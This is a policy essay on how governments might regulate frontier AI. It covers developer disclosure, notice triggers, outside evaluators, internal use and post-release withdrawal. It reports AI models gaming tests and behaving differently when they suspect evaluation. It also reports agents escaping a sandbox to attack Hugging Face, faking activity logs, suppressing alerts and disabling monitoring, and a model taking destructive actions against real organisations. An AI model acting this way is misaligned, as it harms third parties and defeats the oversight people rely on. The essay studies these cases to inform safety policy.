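The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes "information asymmetries" from "gaps in scientific understanding". It notes that policymakers would still face the asymmetries even if scientists closed all the gaps. Full disclosure by a developer would also leave the scientific gaps open.

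If an official had a complete copy of the developer's files on the day before launch, they could find out whether the model had failed the company's test for helping with biological weapons, but not whether someone outside the company would get past the safeguards a month later.

### What the developer knows first

Developers know what they trained their models on but usually keep it to themselves. They have some legitimate reasons, such as security and intellectual property, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Training data matter for safety because, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, filtering them can keep a model from learning about biological threats. Outsiders can hardly find out whether a developer filtered its data, though the developer can tell them months before launch.

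The developer also sees the test results first. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety framework. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a broad goal. OpenAI volunteered this warning, but another company with the same results might have said nothing until launch.

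Safeguard failures are harder to discuss in public because attackers can learn from them. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a regulator would also want to know which requests Astra did not refuse. The failures would matter much more if a few of those requests were for help with attacks on hospitals than if all of them were for help with minor mischief.

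Release plans are private too, including whether outsiders will get to test the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, relies on developers' cooperation. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, September 2026) reported that the company had released the model without giving it to AISI, the first time it had done so. With a compulsory notice, the government would at least have known that the release was coming.

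In the earlier worked example, truthful notice was worth up to $10 million per model, on the assumption that the developer knew whether its model was low-harm or high-harm. A mistake about this costs the same whether the developer or the regulator makes it. If the developer's own tests are wrong 20% of the time, notice saves only $4 million compared with the uniform rule. If they are wrong 10% of the time, it saves $7 million. Filing the same results a month earlier doesn't increase the saving, provided the original notice came early enough to affect the developer's precautions.

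### What nobody knows yet

General-purpose models are hard to assess before launch, in large part because they have no single intended use. Developers test a sample of tasks and hope the results carry over to the rest. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, where models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. A developer could design a better medical test, but it would not cover the questions people ask the same model about law, chemistry or marriage.

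A model's abilities also depend on how people use it. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 31% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems in an independent test. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then built a procedure in which the same model, without retraining, repeatedly checked and corrected its own drafts, and it solved five of the six problems. A filing based on the first result would have badly understated what the model could do, even though neither Google nor the testers would have hidden anything. Tools and added software can improve more dangerous skills in the same way.

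Large numbers of users can also reveal faults that testing misses. A fault that occurs once in a million sessions has a 99.7% chance of not appearing in 3,000 test runs. In a product with 100 million sessions a week, it would appear about 100 times a week. That volume is plausible, since at least 700 million people a week were using the leading AI systems when the 2026 edition appeared. Some users also look for weaknesses on purpose, and someone found a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 only after launch.

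Finding rare events takes a lot of work, even afterwards. In a 2026 review of its records, Anthropic used Claude to examine 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access. It found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. In all four, Claude had been running a cyber test that was supposed to have no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left it connected. These were test runs, not ordinary customers' sessions, but the review shows how much material a company may have to search to find four incidents.

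Models also change after the filing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another study, in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer or more empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Requiring developers to file again after every such change would not have revealed the problem if the new filing contained only benchmark scores.

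A filing is even weaker evidence about the next model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with safeguards off, those two models succeeded in every completed run of the institute's hardest cyber test. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. A regulator that read a thorough and honest notice about Sol would have learned little about how dangerous its successors would be.

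None of this ignorance has to last. Once a model is in use, the developer starts to learn from its records what people do with it, usually before anyone else does. Something nobody knew at launch can therefore become something only the developer knows a few weeks later. This is a reason to require reports throughout a model's life, whether notice is due before or after deployment.

### Why test results may not predict use

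Some tests don't measure what they are meant to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of multiple-choice questions, which models can sometimes answer using shortcuts that would be useless on the real task. Red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, is more flexible but harder to repeat. The results depend on who the experts are, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. If red-teamers report no serious problem, that result means little unless they also report how hard they looked.

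Testers can also see a tendency without foreseeing what it will lead to. Anthropic's launch document for Mythos 5 disclosed that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. In July 2026, AISI gave the model a cyber exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

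The launch document had warned of the general tendency, but a reader could hardly have predicted this from it. Testers can also miss a problem by chance. If the true rate in that exercise was 9 in 43, a tester who tried it only five times would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse at handling warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real work.

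The gap seems to depend on the purpose a model attributes to the test. It was largest in the models that most often misstated that purpose. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that this was a test, it made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and giving them a false purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from the true one.

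This is good news about those six models, but it makes test results harder for regulators to interpret. If tests always made models look better than they are by the same amount, an authority could correct for it, but it can't do so when the error varies with what the model infers about the test's purpose.

### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. It also reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

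The finding means that almost all the good behaviour AISI saw in that test came from a model that had at least considered that it might be in a test, so it is weaker evidence of how the model will behave when that possibility doesn't occur to it. But the model may not have believed it was in a test, and even a model that does believe this may behave exactly as it would otherwise. The model's suspicion was also correct, and the figure doesn't show that it was trying to deceive anyone.

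The 96% also does not show that the model can tell tests from real work. Showing that would require knowing the share of real tasks in which it has the same thought. If that share were also 96%, the thought would not distinguish tests from real work. If it were 4%, the model would be telling the two apart very well, and tests would be much harder to trust.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. An automated investigator examines the model's internal workings as well as its words, and a judge scores each transcript for signs that awareness of a test shaped a real choice. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored above the cut-off for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models, and objects that Anthropic hardly estimates the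 size or direction of the change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because a model that became more careful in 43% of tests would get the same score as one that became less careful in 43%.

One small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same statement barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

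These results may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that mentioning a test made no difference, because peralice's sentence also described roughly what the test was measuring.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models' awareness of being tested had also risen, from near zero to almost the level of American models within a few months.

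Bad behaviour in a test is still useful evidence, even if the model thinks the scene is simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI exercise and found that Mythos 5 often decided, without a valid reason, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. A model that so easily decides people are simulated in a test could do the same in real use, so they advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure.

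An authority should therefore take a failed test seriously and be more cautious about a passed one. In the earlier example of monthly testing, three clean months cut the chance that a model is harmful from 8% to 1.1%. If models' awareness of tests means that a month of testing catches only a quarter of harmful models instead of half, the chance after three clean months is still 3.5%. Weaker tests thus raise the best length of review from three months to five, but reduce its net benefit from $49.2 million to $31.9 million per model.

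### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an evidence dilemma in which governments risk bad rules if they act early and risk harm if they wait for better tests. The dilemma arises partly because developers know things about their models that regulators don't, and partly because there are things neither of them knows. It is made worse because leading systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years.

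The compute threshold, an early rule, became a less reliable indicator of danger as developers found ways other than adding compute to make models more capable. But a government that had waited for a perfect measure would have had no rule in the meantime.

Developers face the same dilemma. In 2025, several of them couldn't rule out through testing that their new models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. The companies took these precautions without proof that the models were dangerous, though critics may think they should have waited to release them. A law can similarly require precautions when a developer can't rule out a dangerous result, and drop them if better evidence shows they aren't needed.

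The 2026 edition reports some progress. More capable open-weight models let more researchers study how such systems behave, and several governments have introduced duties to disclose information and report incidents. Those duties are too new for anyone to know how useful they are, and much will depend on decisions about how to carry them out. For example, according to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, California has to decide how detailed companies' safety frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

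### What each regime reveals

The three regimes differ in the evidence they produce as well as in when it arrives.

| Regime | What the developer already knows | What nobody has tested | What only use can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Authority gets it before release | Authority can demand new tests | Not yet available |
| Advance notice | Authority gets it before release | Authority learns it only if it can test the model or demand tests | Not yet available |
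| Post-launch filing | Authority gets it at or after release | Filing adds nothing unless the law requires tests | Authority gets it if someone notices and reports it |

A regulator with the power to withhold approval can force a developer to produce evidence it would rather not pay for, as the FDA does with drug companies, but that evidence will only cover questions someone thought to ask.

Advance notice only transfers what exists, unless it comes with access to the model, which lets the authority look for what the developer missed.

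Filing after launch adds evidence that neither of the other regimes can provide, but only if someone is monitoring the model. Many companies now use one AI model to monitor another. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, some of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening faster than the institute expected. If monitors miss more incidents, incident reports will be less complete.

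The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release is still necessary but can't be the main means of control. It recommends relying more on staged release, live data from running systems, incident handling and permission that the developer must renew. Staged release is particularly helpful because it produces evidence from use while few people have the model. It reveals less about what millions of users will try, since the partners chosen for early access are usually respectable organisations that don't want to cause trouble.

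### Incentives not to look

A duty to report bad results can discourage a developer from looking for them. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw. Without the duty, a developer that finds the flaw can repair it quietly and avoid $15 million in later losses. The test is then worth 0.2 × $15 million − $2 million = $1 million to the developer, so the developer runs it.

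Now suppose the law requires the developer to report the flaw, and the report leads to a delay that costs $40 million. The test is now worth 0.2 × (15 − 40) − 2 = −$7 million, so a developer that cares only about money skips it. The regulator receives a truthful filing that reports no flaw, and the public is worse off than without the duty to report. These numbers are invented, and a real developer may test anyway because its staff care about safety or its customers insist. But most notices under the old chemicals law arrived without any safety data, which suggests that the problem is real.

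The most direct response is to require the test. In this example, an expected penalty of more than $7 million would be enough to deter a developer from skipping it. Legislators then have to specify which tests are required, and a fixed list goes out of date, as Anthropic found with its own policy. It might be better for them to list the dangers in the law and let an agency update the test methods. Developers should also have to report how many attempts they made and what tools they gave the model, because a required test is easy to do badly.

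A gentler reply is to reduce the cost of reporting bad news. The developer in the example would still run the test if a report cost it less than $5 million. An authority could lower the cost by promising a quick answer, or by letting the release go ahead once the developer has repaired the flaw and shown that the repair works. This would reward the firms that look hardest for flaws. However, some flaws can't be repaired quickly, and reporting those honestly would still be expensive.

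### Outside evaluators

If outsiders test a model, its developer can't avoid finding a problem by not looking for it. AISI's run of 43 attempts produced detailed evidence about Mythos 5, and both the institute and Anthropic published investigations of it. Outsiders also bring their own ideas of what to test, which helps when neither the developer nor the regulator knows about a problem, as well as when the developer knows and keeps it secret.

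How much outside evaluators find depends on when they get access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Tests at that stage couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees, so that they could see how its monitoring and procedures work as well as how the model answers.

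Apollo does this kind of work itself and would gain from such a rule, but its argument about timing is sound. The difficulty is that an evaluator who spends a year among a company's staff may lose independence and come to share their view of what counts as a problem, particularly if the company can end the arrangement. Having an authority choose and pay the evaluators would reduce this risk.

Testing can be dangerous too. After its own incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI first tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. On October 1, AISI announced that it could resume most of its testing. If British law had required AISI's approval before release, developers might have had to wait through that pause or release their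 models without the most important tests. A law that relies on outside evaluators therefore needs more than one evaluator and should specify what happens when they can't work.

### Whistleblowers and secrets

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of a filing. Whistleblower protection mainly helps expose what the company knows but hasn't disclosed, because nobody can leak the result of a test that was never run. But an employee can report that managers cancelled the test, or that they chose an easy version after a hard one had gone badly. The law has to protect reports like these as well as reports of known dangers. It also has to cover staff outside the safety team, which SB 53 does not.

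Companies also worry that even if they file secrets confidentially, officials could leak them or thieves could steal them. The law can punish leaks, and the authority can inspect the most sensitive material at the company's offices so that the government holds no copy to steal.

Confidentiality should protect the authority's tests as well. If the questions become public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well only because they were trained on the answers. The authority could publish the dangers it tests for and the standard it applies while keeping the questions secret. Developers would then have to trust that the questions are fair, so a court or an independent panel should be able to check them when a developer disputes a result.

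## Risks from use inside the company before release

Even notice required before deployment can come too late, because developers test and use models internally long before outsiders get access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into another company's systems. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a duty to give notice before deployment would never have applied to it.

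### How long models stay inside

Outsiders must rely on what companies volunteer to estimate how long staff used a model before its release. SB 53 requires developers to publish a model's release date, but not the date when staff began using it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months after it finished training the model.

Astra, a current model, spent at least 25 days inside OpenAI before release. The company had a working version by August 7, 2026, when it warned about the model's hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On September 1, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would offer Astra first to a small group of organisations. The true gap is longer because the model existed before the tests were finished. OpenAI told Fortune that its response to the July attack and extra safety work had delayed the release by some weeks,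 so caution about release can lengthen the time a model spends inside the company.

A model can also be more dangerous inside the company than it will be after release. Developers often switch off safeguards to test the limits of what a model can do. Staff may also give it access to code and computers that no customer could reach. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks. Internal use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it wrote new tests and added monitoring. It helped that the failures appeared while few people had the model, but those people were using a model whose faults nobody had yet found.

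Using models for AI research adds two more risks. The model may work on the same systems that are supposed to contain it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Research use may also speed up work on the next model, so if a regulator hears only about releases, its knowledge of the company's models could become even more out of date.

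### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be closed off from the internet. Agents running the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) initially said the models were trying to get the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

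According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the agents gained access to five customer datasets and several of Hugging Face's internal credentials. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. The agents also got into four accounts on other online services. The damage was modest, but LawAI points out that it fell on an uninvolved company before OpenAI had finished its internal testing.

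| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face tells the public and says it has informed law enforcement, without knowing whose models were responsible |
| About July 20 | OpenAI realises that its own agents did it |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| August 10 | A California official tells legislators that SB 53 didn't require a report |
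| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

Accounts differ on when the companies first made contact. Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted the victim on July 16, still unaware that it was the source of the attack. CTech, citing Reuters, says the companies didn't communicate about the attack until around July 20. Either way, the victim told law enforcement about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

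OpenAI could have known sooner. The company admitted in its August report that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated for OpenAI, but covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

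At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this is partly because the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to bring out deception, and Mission Local says the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The state would still have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

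A shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference, because OpenAI went public about a day after it made the connection. The news came late because OpenAI hadn't noticed what its agents were doing.

Since the attack, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases of their models getting into other organisations' systems. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but disclosed only 27 publicly. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

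### OpenAI's pauses and staged reviews

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this late stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards. As of August 18, the company's largest planned run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

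The same post describes a new monitoring system. When it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Before July, the company hadn't monitored all of the training and testing in which models used tools.

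Despite these changes, there was another failure on September 20, when an agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Eight days after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

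In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model now has to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Training takes place without internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

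OpenAI wrote these rules for itself and can relax them. But a company that reviews a model before giving it to staff has already written most of what an authority would want at that point, so a law requiring the company to send the authority a copy would add little work.

### California's suit

Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing to hold OpenAI liable after the event. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", Huo reports, and accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

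The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the 80 alleged incidents once per defendant, the penalties would be $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each deceived person as a violation, and with a million deceived customers the total would be $5 billion. This uncertainty makes it hard for a developer to decide how much to spend on containment, which is the problem Kolstad and his co-authors found with liability for new technologies.

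Compensation for Hugging Face's losses would be a weak deterrent too, because the damage was small compared with what such agents might have done. The state addresses the danger more directly in its public-nuisance claim, which seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations. If Bonta wins, the court will in effect write safety rules for one company, months after the attack. OpenAI's complaint that other labs have the same problem is a good argument for a general rule made in advance.

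The suit was also possible only because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and OpenAI traced it to its own test. A victim with weaker security might never have noticed.

### How current law treats internal use

*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't trigger the public transparency report.

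SB 53 separately requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside. The developer must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are confidential, like incident reports, and the office must limit access to staff who need to see them. Developers file the summaries through the channel on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

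These summaries are due on a fixed schedule, so a model can enter and leave internal use between two of them. If summaries are due every 91 days and a model is used internally for 25 days, the chance that a due date falls within that period is about 27%. The duty also covers only assessments of catastrophic risk, and a company could honestly have judged that the risk from a hacking test in a closed environment was well below that level. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

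The EU's Code of Practice covers more of a model's life, because a developer's safety framework has to take account of models it is developing or using as well as those it puts on the market. The developer also runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as a stage of development, an amount of training compute or a change in who has access. However, the full risk assessment is compulsory only before a model goes on the market, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The EU's compute-based notice might reveal that a prototype is coming, but the later duties may not apply if the prototype never goes on the market.

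New York and Illinois will require large developers to file disclosure statements before developing or operating a frontier model, so the requirement covers internal models too. But an official would learn little more from the statements than whom to contact after an incident.

OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to toughen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. According to Goryachev, the company wants the law to require monitoring during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. State Senator Scott Wiener believes SB 1047, his earlier bill, which was vetoed, would have covered the July attack. The bill would at least have required annual outside audits, though nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the weakness in time.

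### What could trigger notice

Any earlier duty to give notice needs a trigger. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider, from January 2027, whether developers can find out early that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The table applies similar tests to five possible triggers and shows whether each would have covered OpenAI's July prototype.

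| Trigger | How early | How easily verified | False alarms | The July prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Earliest | Hard, because labs run many experiments | Most, since plans change and runs fail | Covered |
| Compute threshold | Usually during training | Fairly easy from the developer's records, hard from outside | Many, and rising as computing gets cheaper | Covered if large enough |
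| Measured capability | Once a working version exists | Hard, because results depend on the developer's tests | Few if the tests are good | Perhaps too late |
| First internal use | Often weeks or months before release | Access logs and staff can confirm it | Some, since not every model is dangerous or released | Covered only if testing counts as use |
| First outside access | Latest | Easiest, because outsiders know they have it | Fewest unreleased models | Never covered |

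A compute threshold produces more false alarms over time. The lead drafters of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the Act's threshold, most of them well behind the frontier. A higher threshold would help, but it would miss a small model that was unusually good at something dangerous.

A trigger based on measured capability is closer to what a regulator cares about. Astra's result on August 7 would have been a sensible trigger, and it came more than three weeks before the planned limited release. But the July attack happened during a test of hacking ability. If notice is due only after a test has shown that a model is dangerous, the test takes place without notice. A developer that expects a dangerous result could also put off the test.

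First internal use seems the most useful single trigger, provided the law defines "use" broadly. Counting only use by staff would be too narrow, because the July attack came from a test and the September incident from a training run. OpenAI's response suggests a better definition, based on access to tools. Its first pause applied to models that could run code or use tools with possible internet access, and it now requires the new monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol undergo reinforcement learning or tests with tools. A law could require notice before a model above a set capability level first gets tools, including in training and tests. Someone would have to keep that level up to date, and a company could dispute whether an unfinished model had reached it.

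A rule can also combine two triggers, with a short registration when a training run starts and a full examination when the resulting model is given tools. Suppose developers start 20 large training runs a year, and six of the resulting models are given tools. If a full examination takes 60 staff-days, examining every run at the start would take 1,200 staff-days, and there would be no finished models to examine. Registering each run in one staff-day and fully examining only the six models would take 20 + 360 = 380 staff-days. The authority would know from the registration when to expect the fuller filing, and whom to ask if it didn't arrive.

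### Secrets, and models that don't exist yet

Developers object that early notice gives away their plans. A rival could use the size and date of a training run to estimate when to expect a new model, and could gain far more from details of the method. An authority can limit this danger by keeping the filing confidential and asking for little at the start. It doesn't need the training recipe to know that a run is about to begin, how the company will contain the model and who can shut it down.

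The other objection is that a notice filed before training describes a model that doesn't exist yet, so its forecasts of the model's abilities may be wrong. A company held to its forecasts may make them too vague to be useful. The EU code allows for changes in information about future developments, and SB 53's ban on false statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

But the company's network, its monitoring and its rules for stopping a run all exist before the model does, and these failed in July and September. An early notice could describe them accurately even if every forecast about the model turned out wrong. The authority would still have to check the description. A notice based on OpenAI's September safety case would have included the claim that the model couldn't reach the internet. In October, METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's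 internal systems.

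## Withdrawing a model after release

No review catches every fault, whether the developer files notice before training or on launch day. A government can deal with the remaining faults after release, as long as someone finds the harm and stops it quickly. The speed required depends on how useful the model is and how dangerous it might be.

### How long the harm lasts

Suppose a government is deciding whether to make a finished model wait *W* weeks for a review. The model has a chance *p* of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it does harm worth *D* a week until someone stops it, *T* weeks after release. The review catches a share *s* of dangerous models, and each week of waiting costs society *B*, the benefit people would have had from the model. Waiting pays if

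*s × p × D × T > B × W*

The left side is the expected harm that the review prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost to the delay.

If *p* = 5%, *D* = $400 million a week and *s* = 50%, the review prevents 0.5 × 0.05 × $400 million = $10 million of expected harm for each week the harm would have lasted. If *B* = $30 million a week and *W* = 4 weeks, waiting costs 4 × $30 million = $120 million. So waiting pays only if the harm would last more than 12 weeks. These figures are illustrative, and the threshold is very sensitive to them.

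| Change to the example | Waiting pays if harm would last more than |
|---|---|
| None | 12 weeks |
| Chance of danger 1% instead of 5% | 60 weeks |
| Review catches 25% instead of 50% | 24 weeks |
| Weekly benefit $100 million instead of $30 million | 40 weeks |
| Weekly harm $4 billion instead of $400 million | 1.2 weeks |

People who disagree about notice often disagree about *p* and *D*, which are hard to settle. *T* is different because policy can change it. Monitoring, incident reports and a legal power to withdraw a model all shorten *T*.

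*T* must also be an average over dangerous models, and that average can be much longer than the typical time. If nine in ten dangerous models are withdrawn after two weeks and the tenth stays in use for two years, the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 104 = 12.2 weeks, just past the break-even point.

The rule assumes that harm builds up evenly. If the damage would instead come all at once, the four-week wait is worth its cost when the damage would exceed $4.8 billion (12 × $400 million).

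The rule leaves out harmless models that a review wrongly blocks, the extra care a developer may take when it expects a review, and harm from internal use, which can continue during the wait. It also leaves out the burden that withdrawal places on customers who have built products on the model.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists have studied similar choices with beliefs that change as evidence comes in. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy whose sectors can each switch to a new technology. It improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some sectors that have already switched can't switch back. A sector should adopt the technology when

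*yearly gain > μ × λ × η × L*

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and *L* is the lasting loss if it can't.

Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so the best path starts slowly, with the least dangerous uses, and speeds up later. If *μ* starts at 10% and *λ* is 0.5, *μ* falls to 2.4% after three years without a disaster. Three years is a long time in AI, so the evidence helps only if it carries over from one model to the next.

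In the model, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Harm grows with the technology's abilities, and when future gains are enormous, a short delay loses only a small part of them.

The term that matters most for withdrawal is *η*. If it falls from 100% to 10%, the gain needed to justify adoption falls by 90%. But *η* isn't always small when a developer can switch off a model. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

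Their theory assumes that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harm comes to light only through use, which can reverse the advice.

Suppose a model brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and causes damage of 4 in each period if it is. Full release reveals whether it is dangerous after one period, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. The first period has an expected value of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. If society can then withdraw a dangerous model, the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63, so the release is worth 0.43 overall. If nobody can withdraw it, the expected loss repeats and the release is worth −0.38. At a 20% risk, full release is still best if society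 can withdraw the model, but partial release is best if it can't.

The right assumption depends on the danger. Testers can measure in a laboratory how much a model helps someone design a virus, and nobody should want to learn that from actual use. A chatbot's effect on its users over many months is much harder to learn without observing actual use.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability together

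*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) combines testing before launch and learning after it in one model. Tests before launch cost money but hurt nobody, while evidence after launch arrives at no direct cost but the public suffers if the product is bad. The best policy sets three cut-offs for confidence that the product is good. The firm should give up testing if confidence falls below the lowest cut-off and launch if it rises above the highest. After launch, it should withdraw the product if confidence falls below the middle one.

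A product can therefore rightly stay on the market at a level of confidence that wouldn't have justified launching it. This is partly because withdrawal is final in this model, so it ends any chance of learning that the product was good after all. A temporary suspension gives up less, so an authority could reasonably order one on weaker evidence.

In Henry and colleagues' economic model, a firm facing no regulation or liability would launch at once and never withdraw. If the firm collects all the benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm of a bad one leads it to the right decisions. If much of the benefit goes to other people, full liability makes the firm test too little and withdraw too soon. They conclude that when the benefits to others are large enough, the law should drop liability and set lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal.

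Frontier models probably have large benefits for people other than their developers, which would favour leniency. But evidence arrives gradually in the main model, and a lenient standard is much riskier if the bad news could be a catastrophe.

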